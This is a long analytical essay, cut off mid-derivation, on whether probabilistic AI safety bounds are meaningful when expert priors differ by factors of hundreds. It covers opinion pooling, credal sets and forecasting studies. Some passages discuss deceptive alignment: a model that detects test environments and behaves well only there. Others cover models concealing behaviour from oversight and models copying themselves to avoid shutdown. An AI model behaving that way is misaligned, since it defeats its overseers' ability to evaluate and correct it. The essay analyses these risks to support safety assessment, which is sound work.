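# Whether probabilistic AI safety bounds mean anything when the priors are disputed

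## What a probabilistic safety bound is and where the prior enters

A probabilistic safety bound is a claimed upper limit on the probability that a system causes a specified harm. An engineer might claim that the controller of a power grid has at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a blackout. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such figures for decades. Since about 2024, some AI researchers have argued that developers of powerful AI systems should have to produce them too.

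Analysts calculate a probabilistic safety bound from a description of the world and evidence about the system. The calculation usually also needs a prior, which is the probability assigned to each competing hypothesis about the system before the evidence came in. For jet engines the prior hardly matters, because engineers have so many hours of running data that almost any reasonable prior leads to the same answer. There is very little data on catastrophic harm from advanced AI, and informed people's priors differ by factors of hundreds. Researchers disagree about whether a bound still means anything under those conditions.

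### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the proposal and gave its usual definition. The paper first objects that developers check their models largely by red-teaming, or trying to provoke bad behaviour, which finds failures but puts no limit on the ones it misses. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got round its safeguards within a day of release. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory of structures.

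A guaranteed safe AI system, on their definition, comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world outside it;
- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which of those effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which checks the system against the specification and returns a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as computation increases.

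For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the other road users, the weather and the car's own parts. The specification would be a ranked set of driving rules. Under the definition, the world model should also cover every future effect relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible, and the specification should encode the risks society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.

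The guarantee holds with respect to the world model. That qualification stays in place even for the strongest results. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, and level 9 includes a formal proof that the probability of failure is zero, to which they attach the words "relative to the world model". If the model contains no pedestrians who run into the road, a proof of zero collisions is compatible with a car that hits them. (For the car they also want monitors that check, during driving, whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system for when they fail.)

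A footnote in the paper quantifies this. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy is provably safe in the model over n steps. Then the policy should satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, an ε of one in a million gives a bound of 99.9%, and an ε of one in a thousand gives 37%. The proof is the same in both cases and does not determine ε, so somebody has to judge how far to trust the model, and competent people may disagree.

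The definition also leaves open whether to use one world model, a set of them, or a probability distribution over several. This choice determines whether a prior enters. With a distribution, the analyst infers from the data how probable each theory of the world is, and that inference has to start from a prior over theories. With a set, the verifier must check the specification against every member, and the members have no weights. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a set for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and legibly. They use the term Bayesian uncertainty when every possibility gets a probability, and Knightian uncertainty (after the economist Frank Knight) when the analyst assigns no single probability. They call handling both a key challenge and do not settle how to combine them.

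### A system that has passed n tests

The paper's simplest example of a quantitative assessment is a car that drives a million miles without the test driver stepping in. Dalrymple and colleagues infer that on the same kind of road the car will "probably" fail less often than once per million miles. But a car that truly averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of driving that far without one. After seeing the test result, an analyst who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely would be 63% sure that the rate is below one per million miles, while an analyst who began with strong reasons to expect a worse car would be less sure.

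A stripped-down case makes the parts visible. Suppose a system is either sound, with one chance in a million of failing on any run, or flawed, with one chance in a thousand. Two kinds of uncertainty are present. Which runs fail is a matter of chance, and would remain so even for someone who knew everything about the system. Whether the system is sound or flawed is a matter of ignorance: there is a fact about it, and the assessor lacks it. (The technical terms are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.)

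Now the system passes n tests in a row. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the evidence. A flawed system passes n tests with probability 0.999ⁿ, which for a thousand tests is about 0.37, while a sound one passes them almost certainly. The ratio of these two numbers, again about 0.37, is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem then gives the updated odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

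The posterior is the assessor's probability after the evidence. For example, one assessor might give "flawed" a prior of 0.001 and another might give it 0.25.

| Prior that the system is flawed | Posterior after 1,000 clean tests | Posterior after 10,000 clean tests | Posterior after any number of clean tests, if the flaw shows only outside them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.00000005 | 0.001 |
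| 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.000015 | 0.25 |

The evidence multiplies both assessors' odds by the same factor, so the ratio between their odds does not change. Their disagreement still matters a good deal after one thousand tests, but for most purposes it no longer matters after ten thousand, because both probabilities are then tiny.

The last column covers deceptive alignment, which Dalrymple and colleagues warn about. A deceptively aligned system detects features that occur only in the test environment and behaves well there in order to pass. It passes the tests as reliably as a sound system, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and each assessor's probability stays the same. More testing of the same sort would not help. For this kind of harm, any disagreement about the prior remains in full in the bound.

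An assessor who sees no good reason to choose between priors of 0.001 and 0.25 can keep both values and everything between them. This gives a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions used in place of a single one. Updating every member on the thousand clean tests gives posteriors from 0.0004 to 0.11, and these two ends are the lower and upper probability that the system is flawed. The width of the range reflects the assessor's ignorance, whereas a single figure from the middle, such as 0.04, would look the same whether it was based on a lot of data or none.

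### How far apart the priors are

The two assessors' priors come from a real disagreement. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a study in which a group of "skeptics" put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.001 and a "concerned" group put it at 0.25, which is 250 times higher. The Forecasting Research Institute published these figures in March 2024, from an exercise in which people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. The estimates cover the whole world over most of a century, so the example above uses only their spread.

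According to Lohn, the concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics gave weight to the observation that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics tended to doubt. These differences are mostly not about data, and it is hard to think of a benchmark result that would settle them. In a separate forecasting exercise that Lohn cites, superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a median probability of 0.0038 for extinction by 2100, much closer to the sceptics. In September 2026, CBS News reported an estimate toward the concerned end from one researcher at a leading laboratory, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

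Lohn thinks that uncertainty in this field comes more from ignorance than from chance, and that a single probability hides this. He wants experts to report two more quantities, Belief and Plausibility, to show how strong the evidence is on each side.

### Who wants the numbers, and what laboratories give instead

Calls for numerical risk estimates come from more than one research programme. In *Singapore Consensus*, which sets out research priorities from a conference of more than a hundred participants from 11 countries, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) list quantitative risk assessment as an important open area. They argue that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. Dalrymple and colleagues add the political argument that once developers must state a number, society can set a limit, such as a maximum yearly rate for accidents of a given size.

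The most direct attempt to build the machinery is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI that would assess the real-world consequences of powerful systems so that they could be deployed only with mathematical guarantees. ARIA has since dropped that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that frontier models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations. He now expected many of the capabilities the gatekeeper workflow needed to arrive without ARIA's funding, and he stopped the selection of a team to develop them.

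*Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 of the programme thesis (May 2026), by his successor, Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme moved the £18 million it had set aside for machine learning into open-source tools that AI agents can use to write formally verified software and other artefacts, starting with cybersecurity.

Interest in bounds continued after the change. Ammann wants a modelling language "that hosts both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty", and gives as an example specification an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. But the new starting point suits bounds better, because a world model for a piece of software consists largely of facts about code and hardware, so comparatively little depends on a prior over theories. That is less true of epidemics and national economies, which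 are also on Ammann's list. For these, the thesis allows that the work may need richer representations of uncertainty, and may have to verify that models are consistent rather than correct.

The companies that train the strongest models have taken other approaches. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, holds that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI defines as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk. This definition allows but does not require the argument to end in a probability. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds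 its own complexity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the safeguards the company relies on from training to release: sandboxes, alignment tests, blocking mechanisms and monitoring.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates risk in words. It argues that severe, pervasive and so far unknown misalignment (a model pursuing ends its developers did not intend) is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. A post on the forum LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic…*, explains that Anthropic splits the expected harm into a sum of terms, each a product of factors, as in a numerical bound. Anthropic then gives most of the factors labels such as "low" or "somewhat low" and, according to the post, leaves one unrated. Labels cannot be multiplied, so a reader cannot check whether the overall rating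 follows from the parts.

The most important claim, according to the post, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. The later claims depend on this one because they count the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence of safety. If a misaligned model could conceal its behaviour, a clean record would be about as probable from it as from an aligned model, as in the last column of the table, and would be very weak evidence of safety.

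The labels do change in response to events. In September, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Readers can't tell from the labels whether the risk estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold. The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with it while describing such marginal assessments as "a function of vibes". Outside review has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the company's internal report alone and called their review relatively lightweight. Still, labels have an advantage when informed people's estimates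 differ by a factor of 250, because any single number Anthropic published would represent only one party's view.

### Four answers

People disagree about how to estimate the probability that the system with a thousand clean tests will fail on its next run. Those who want a best estimate would have the assessor choose one prior and report the result; a prior of 0.1 for "flawed" gives about 0.00004. Those who want a worst case would keep the whole range of priors and report the highest result, about 0.0001, which comes from the prior of 0.25. Defenders of error rates use no prior. A system with a failure rate above 0.003 has less than a 5% chance of passing all thousand tests, so a tester who reports a failure rate of "at most 0.003" after every such clean record will be wrong at most 5% of the time, whatever the true rate. Sceptics point out that all these figures assume the next run resembles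 the tests, and that is what is most in doubt.

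## The case for a single prior

Most people who want the assessor to choose one prior and report the result are Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief. On this view, an assessor who gives a harm a probability of 0.00004 is reporting how confident she is that it will happen, given what she knows. A colleague who knows other things can report a different figure without either of them being mistaken. Bayesians accept a prior that little data supports, because it only has to express what somebody believes.

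### Why one number

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defended this view in the 1930s with an argument about betting. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a system causes harm this year. De Finetti took your probability of harm to be the price at which you would either buy or sell that ticket. Prices that break the rules of probability expose you to a guaranteed loss. If you price the ticket on harm at 10 cents and a ticket on no harm at 85 cents, an opponent can buy both from you for 95 cents, and you will owe $1 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

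Leonard Savage, an American statistician, started from preferences instead. In 1954 he assumed that a rational person can rank any two options, and that someone who would prefer one option to another whether or not some event occurs should also prefer it before finding out. From these and a few further axioms he proved that the person chooses as if she had exactly one probability for every event. To find it, offer her a prize if the system causes harm, or the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn of 1,000 is red. With no red balls she will bet on the system, and with 1,000 she will bet on the urn. If she switches at 40, her probability of harm is about 0.04. (This works badly for human extinction, after which nobody could collect.)

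In both arguments, the single number comes from requiring the agent to choose. De Finetti's bettor must name one price at which she will take either side of a bet, and Savage's agent must rank every pair of options. Someone who would pay at most 0.1 cents for the ticket and sell it for no less than 25 cents avoids the Dutch book by declining to trade at prices in between. However, the philosopher Adam Elga has argued that she may then turn down a pair of bets that together guarantee a profit.

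Bayesians answer that regulators making safety decisions often can't avoid committing to a probability. A regulator has to either license a system or refuse. If the system would bring $1 billion in benefits and the harm would cost $1 trillion, licensing it has a positive expected value only if the probability of harm is below 0.001. A regulator who licenses it is acting as if the probability is below that threshold, even if she says she has no number in mind.

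Defenders of a single prior also argue that it can reflect how much someone knows, even though a single figure looks the same whether it rests on a lot of data or none. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 0.5, and still does after ten heads in a row. Someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely also starts at 0.5, but after ten heads she gives 0.92. Each has one prior, and the difference in their knowledge shows up in how far new evidence moves them. An assessor could make this visible by publishing her whole distribution along with the headline figure.

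These arguments don't determine which prior to use. Priors of 0.001 and 0.25 both avoid a Dutch book and satisfy Savage's axioms. A Bayesian who wants to give a regulator one number therefore has to combine the two priors or collect evidence until the difference between them no longer matters.

### Combining 0.001 and 0.25

The average of the two probabilities is 0.126. Many forecasters prefer to average the odds instead. The two opinions correspond to odds of 1 to 999 and 1 to 3, and the geometric mean of these odds (the square root of their product) is about 1 to 55, which is a probability of 0.018. For the same two opinions, the methods give answers that differ sevenfold.

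*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) compares these rules with a third, which multiplies the probabilities without taking a root. It argues that the choice of rule depends on the information behind the opinions. Multiplying suits people who began with the same prior and then each found separate evidence. If two inspectors started at even odds and each found different reasons to think a system safe, their combined evidence is stronger than either's alone, so their joint probability of harm should be lower than both individual probabilities. The rule combines 0.001 and 0.25 into 0.0003, which is below even the sceptics' figure. Multiplying would be a mistake here, because the sceptical and concerned forecasters had largely considered the same arguments and disagreed about what to make of them.

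Dietrich and List defend the geometric mean for pooling the probabilities of people who share their information. Its main attraction is that the group gets the same result whether it pools before or after updating on a new piece of shared evidence. For example, the order would not matter if the evidence were an incident a thousand times more probable if the system is going to cause harm than if it is not.

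| Rule | Pooled prior | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 0.126 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.018 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product of the odds | 0.0003 | 0.25 | 0.997 |

Dietrich and List point out that under the other two rules, someone who controls when the evidence comes out can influence the group's conclusion. Multiplying is especially bad when both people update first, because it counts one incident twice.

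The geometric mean of odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on LessWrong, gives an example with three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. Each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of the odds gives every outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. The group can rescale the probabilities to total 100%, but then the probability of one outcome depends on which others it asked about.

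This is a serious problem for a safety bound. Suppose the sceptic splits her 0.001 into 0.0009 for a cyberattack and 0.0001 for a pandemic, while the concerned assessor splits his 0.25 into 0.05 and 0.20. Pooling the two harms separately and rescaling gives a total of 0.013, compared with 0.018 when they are pooled as one harm, even though neither assessor has changed their mind. Splitting the harm further can lower the total but never raise it, so a developer would have a reason to list harms separately.

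The post also warns that one extreme opinion can shift a geometric mean almost anywhere. If the concerned assessor says 0.25 and a second expert says one in a trillion, the geometric mean is below one in a million, but the average is still 0.125. The author prefers averaging because expected costs depend on probabilities, not odds, and because it is the correct rule for someone who believes one of the experts is right but has no idea which.

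Commenters on the post disagreed. One imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery, where nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The average is about one in a hundred, which would make the tickets a bargain. Another simulated forecasters who had each seen a different amount of the same stream of evidence. Averaging log odds did better, because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from people who had seen more. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives another reason averages do poorly. Someone whose real view is close to zero has much more room to err upward than downward, so random error pulls the average toward 0.5.

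The commenter with the simulation also cited Metaculus, a forecasting site where averaging log odds has consistently done better on yes-or-no questions. This is evidence for using the geometric mean of odds on questions that resolve, but it doesn't obviously carry over to extinction by 2100, because nobody will be able to score those forecasts in time.

Pooling would be easier if the group knew whom to trust, since each of these rules can give some people more weight. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk…*, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for a basis for such weights in its 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters. Accuracy on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved had almost no correlation with participants' beliefs about long-term risk, so a good short-term record does not yet favour either the high priors or the low ones.

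More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that seeks a single number from a group of frontier language models forecasting catastrophic events. The best models now approach the accuracy of superforecasters. But if accuracy on short-term questions does not show which people to believe about catastrophe, it probably does not show which models to believe either.

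### Letting the evidence decide

Bayesians have usually put more faith in evidence than in pooling, and a theorem supports them. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people with different priors who watch the same stream of data will come to agree, provided that their priors meet a compatibility condition. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe this condition as agreement about which events are possible.

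Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, give the exact statement. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for everything they might ever observe. P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if P gives probability 0 to every event to which Q gives 0. The distance between two opinions is the largest gap between them on any event:

d(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|, taken over all events A

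Suppose two people with priors P and Q receive the same growing body of evidence, and it eventually settles every question at issue. If P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, the person with prior P assigns probability 1 to the distance between their updated opinions shrinking to zero. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that if Q is also absolutely continuous with respect to P, both people assign probability 1 to this convergence. Savage and others used results of this kind to answer the objection that personal probabilities make science subjective.

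The condition has little to do with how far apart the two people begin. Nielsen and Stewart note that probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 can satisfy it, while 0.000001 and exactly 0 cannot. It can also fail where neither person seems dogmatic. One engineer might be sure that a system fails on exactly 0.1% of runs, and another that it fails on exactly 0.11%. Both regard any finite test record as possible, but each gives probability 0 to the long-run frequency the other expects, so no amount of testing will change either one's mind. Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality does not require people to satisfy the condition, and that assuming they do means assuming a good deal of agreement from the start.

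The assessors with priors of 0.001 and 0.25 satisfy the condition of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, since both allow that the system may be sound or flawed. But the theorem describes only the limit and doesn't bound how long they take to approach it. It also measures disagreement by subtraction, and for small probabilities the ratio often matters more. Evidence that divided both assessors' odds of harm by 1,000, which is very strong by most standards, would leave their probabilities near 0.000001 and 0.00033. These differ by only 0.0003, so by the theorem's measure the assessors have nearly merged. Yet one probability is still about 333 times the other, and under a safety threshold of 0.00001 the system would pass by the first and fail by the second. The ratio has grown from its original 250 because for tiny probabilities it nearly equals the ratio of the odds, which was 333 from the start.

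If the tests separate sound systems from flawed ones, the remedy is to run more of them. In the earlier example, the sceptical assessor's probability that the system is flawed drops below 0.00001 after about 4,600 clean tests, and the concerned assessor's after about 10,400. A stricter threshold would require more tests from both but would leave the difference at about 5,800. The disagreement therefore adds a fixed number of tests, which a developer could simply run.

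Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, describes science as a way of reaching this kind of agreement. She doubts that people will ever agree on "subtle questions of priors", but thinks that scientific institutions let them agree on where the giant likelihood ratios lie. The process is slow. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of human carbon dioxide emissions, and Cotra estimates that anything like a scientific consensus took about eighty more years to form.

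### When the evidence fits both sides

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay posted on LessWrong in February 2026, denies that evidence will bring estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe into agreement. The author accepts Bayesian reasoning and uses it to make the argument. The essay calls a probability "canonical" if the available evidence pushes all reasonable scientific frameworks toward a similar figure. The chance that a large asteroid hits the earth is canonical, although nobody has seen such an impact, because everyone accepts the same orbital mechanics and each new observation adds information about the asteroid's path.

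The essay argues that, with AI, people disagree about the mechanism. One model of the world predicts disaster after a long quiet period and another predicts no disaster at all, and both fit the quiet period equally well. The likelihood ratio stays near 1, as it does for the deceptive system that passes every test. The essay calls this evidential screening.

Some arithmetic supports the point. A forecaster who gives extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.25 gives survival 0.75, while a sceptic gives it 0.999, so even a safe century would produce a likelihood ratio of only about 0.75. If the risk is spread evenly over 75 years, one safe year gives a ratio of 0.996. The essay goes further and claims that a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors untouched. That is too strong for a forecaster like this one, who at the same yearly risk would give a thousand safe years a probability of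 about 0.02.

One might hope to escape by finding a prior that everyone ought to accept. The best-known candidate is due to Ray Solomonoff, who proposed in the 1960s that each hypothesis should get a weight that halves with every extra bit in the shortest computer program that expresses it. Simple theories then start ahead of complicated ones. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. The essay's examples are the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has compared building superhuman AI to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who answered with a parable about an incoming asteroid. In a language built around Yudkowsky's concepts, disaster through a deceptive AI might take few bits to describe. In one built around Bostrom's it might take many, and stable institutions few. (The author treats both men as illustrations and does not claim that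 either reasons this way.)

Averaging over many models does not solve the problem if a change of language favours a whole family of them. Suppose the high-risk models put the probability of harm at 0.25 and the low-risk models put it at 0.001. If one language gives the high-risk family a net advantage of five bits, the prior odds are 32 to 1 in that family's favour and the overall probability of harm is 0.24. If another language gives the same advantage to the low-risk family, the overall probability is 0.009.

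According to the essay, the answer is not arbitrary, because a mathematical result called the invariance theorem limits the disagreement to the number of bits needed to translate between the two languages. In practice, this limit is far too loose to bring 0.001 and 0.25 any closer. Their odds differ by a factor of 333, a difference of less than nine bits, while a program that translates one ordinary programming language into another takes thousands.

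New evidence can also widen a disagreement. Nielsen and Stewart prove that shared evidence moves two people's probabilities for an event further apart exactly when it lowers the lower probability and raises the higher one. In one of their examples, two people both give an event a probability of 0.5, and after they watch the same fair coin land heads, one gives it 0.1 and the other 0.9. Neither has made an error, because they disagreed from the start about a related fact that determines what heads indicates about the event. The essay gives a similar hypothetical case for AI, in which a new model finds large numbers of unknown security flaws. One camp concludes that capabilities are advancing faster than control, and the other that the scare will bring regulation in time.

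A commenter on the essay replied that strong evidence is common, because people who argue about AI catastrophe rely on models of algorithms, economics and politics that an observer can check against the rest of the world. The commenter added that a perfect reasoner could even simulate a million civilisations building superintelligence and count the disasters. The author answered that data are useful only if they discriminate between the hypotheses, and that computing power cannot supply missing data. The commenter seems to be right about a perfect reasoner, since both camps accept the same physics and unlimited computation would show what follows from it. Human assessors cannot do that calculation, so the essay's description is closer to the truth for them.

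But the essay's theorem assumes without proof that the likelihood ratio is near 1, meaning that the evidence does little to discriminate between the views. Whether that holds for a particular pair of views is a question of fact, and the example of the security flaws suggests that it often won't. If a camp expects a scare to bring regulation, and several scares pass without any new rules, its view has lost some support.

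The essay also makes an argument about definitions that mostly doesn't apply to safety bounds. No finite record could confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", so any workable test for it will misclassify some futures. A safety bound can cover an event that people can check, such as a blackout lasting more than a day.

### Agreeing beforehand on what would count

The essay's remedy is for rival camps to agree on precursors, which are observable events that must come before the catastrophe. One suggested precursor is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. Before looking at the evidence, the camps would also agree on which way each precursor would shift their estimates. Evidence about precursors would then distinguish between the camps' views even if no one had observed the catastrophe.

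The forecasters behind the figures of 0.001 and 0.25 had already tried something close to this in the spring of 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds and most of which would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, the sceptics' median forecast had moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

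One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find a model with dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The two sides agreed on the direction, as the essay requires: a positive finding would make the sceptics more worried, and a negative one would reassure the concerned. For a typical pair of participants, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 in expectation, or by about 5%. The actual result could move them further than this average, but probably not by a factor of hundreds. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the value of a good crux with a sceptic at 1% who would go to 3.4% if the event happened and 0.4% if it did not. The rise to 3.4% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.5.

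Other results in the same study are more favourable to the Bayesian. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The median date when the sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Much of the dispute over 2100 is therefore about speed, and new evidence about speed keeps arriving. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The likelihood ratio from that one result is nearly 4 in the experts' favour, whereas the sceptical and concerned forecasters' odds of extinction differ by a factor of 333.

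## The case for a set of priors

An assessor may be unable to choose between priors of 0.001 and 0.25 or to find evidence that brings them together. She can then keep the whole credal set between them, update every prior in it, and use the highest result as her safety bound. Statisticians call this robust Bayesian analysis. It drops only the Bayesian requirement that a rational person have a single probability for every event.

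### Reasons to leave a probability open

Isaac Levi, an American philosopher, argued against that requirement from the 1970s onward. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he said that a person's refusal to name a probability may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one, rather than from confusion about what she thinks.

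The philosopher James Joyce makes a similar point about ignorance. He argues that if you know nothing about two teams, it is a mistake to give either an exact chance of winning, because your evidence doesn't support such a definite belief or the definite plan for learning that comes with it. He is replying to Bayesians who say that how far new evidence moves a prior shows how much someone knows. But two people who know equally little can move by different amounts. After ten heads in a row, someone who started by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely gives tails a probability of 0.083 on the next toss. Someone who started from the Jeffreys prior, another standard way of expressing ignorance, gives it 0.045, although neither knows more about the coin than the other.

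Peter Walley, a statistician, dealt with the betting argument by letting a bettor's buying and selling prices differ. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if harm occurs. A bettor who would buy it for at most 0.1 cents and sell it for no less than 25 cents has a lower probability of 0.001 and an upper probability of 0.25. Pericchi reports in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (1998) that Walley proved such a bettor can be coherent without making arbitrarily fine distinctions between probabilities.

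James Berger's reasons were more practical. A statistician who asks an expert for a prior usually gets a few rough judgements and then picks a convenient curve that fits them, so it is worth checking whether another curve would have changed the answer. In *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, Berger describes the subject as "the study of the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs". Nobody needs to argue about the prior if every plausible one leads to nearly the same posterior, but a wide range of posteriors is a warning that the answer depends heavily on the prior.

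Berger and Walley would choose the priors in the set differently. For Berger, each prior should be one that a sensible person could hold. On the reading that Pericchi associates with Walley, only the set as a whole has to make sense. Pericchi describes it as "a reasonable class of priors and not a class of reasonable priors". The difference affects how to read a safety bound, because the highest figure in the range may come from a prior that nobody believes. People do defend the priors of 0.001 and 0.25, but the more general methods below usually produce a worst case that nobody defends.

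Anthony DiGiovanni's January 2025 essay *Should you go with your best guess?* restates the argument. His main example is whether campaigning for a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. A pause might give safety research time to catch up. It might also come too early to help, or bind only the careful developers. Even after a lot of thought, you may be unable to say that a reduction is more likely than an increase, but also not think the two are equally likely.

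A small piece of extra evidence distinguishes this state of mind from a probability of exactly 0.5. Suppose your evidence includes an open letter for a pause with 34,000 signatures, and the number rises to 40,000. If your probability had been exactly 0.5, the new signatures should tip you towards the pause. DiGiovanni thinks that small additions like this often shouldn't tip you. With a credal set, your range might move from 0.40–0.70 to 0.41–0.71, so you have learned something but still have no overall verdict.

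An appendix to the essay, mostly by Jesse Clifton, traces the disagreement to the axiom of completeness, which requires a person to judge, for any two events, that one is more likely or that both are equally likely. If her comparisons satisfy completeness and a few other conditions, her beliefs match a single probability distribution. The philosopher Richard Bradley showed that if she drops completeness and meets one further coherence condition, her beliefs match a set of distributions instead. Savage's axioms include a similar requirement, that a rational person can rank any two options. Someone who does not accept that requirement has no reason to accept his conclusion that she must have one probability for every event.

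One objection is that the ends of the range are as arbitrary as a single number, since there is no clear reason to choose 0.001 to 0.25 over 0.0005 to 0.3. DiGiovanni concedes that any exact endpoints are somewhat arbitrary, but replies that a set is still less arbitrary than a point. That is fair as a description of belief, but arbitrary endpoints matter more for a safety bound, because the bound is one of the endpoints.

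Another objection is that people always find some members of the set more plausible than others, so they should weight the members and average them into a single prior. DiGiovanni answers that the weights are usually as hard to justify as the original number. Equal weights don't help, because what counts as equal depends on how you describe the problem. In an example he takes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. The probability that a cube's side is under half a metre is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, but 1/4 if all face areas are.

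Failure rates have the same problem. Suppose a system's failure rate lies somewhere between one in a million and one in ten. If every rate is equally likely, there is a 1% chance that it is below one in a thousand. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, the chance is 60%.

Defenders of single numbers also point to forecasters, whose precise estimates beat chance even on murky geopolitical questions. DiGiovanni accepts this but doubts it holds for unprecedented events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, which gives his doubt some support.

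I find no argument among these that an assessor should act on the top of the range.

 That would take a separate argument about decisions.

### Allowing for a mistake in the prior

The assessor still has to say which priors go into the set. Pericchi warns that including all of them usually produces a range from 0 to 1, even though it seems the honest way to express ignorance. This happens because the set of all priors contains one that gives "unsafe" a probability of 1, and no evidence can lower that.

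A common compromise is the ε-contamination class. The assessor starts with a base prior, her best attempt at a single one, and then allows for a share ε of error in it. The set contains every mixture of the form

(1 − ε) × base prior + ε × any other prior

According to *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval* (Sivaganesan, 1993), the statistician Peter Huber first studied the posterior ranges of this class in 1973.

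Suppose the base prior gives "unsafe" a probability b. The other prior can give it anything from 0 to 1, so before any evidence the lower and upper probabilities are

lower = (1 − ε)b  and  upper = u = (1 − ε)b + ε

*Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features*, a machine-learning paper from 2026, takes the same two formulas from work by Larry Wasserman and Joseph Kadane.

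Now the evidence arrives. Let λ be the likelihood ratio for "unsafe" against "safe". A higher prior always leads to a higher posterior, so the worst posterior comes from the worst prior. Bayes' theorem gives

upper posterior = λu / (λu + 1 − u)

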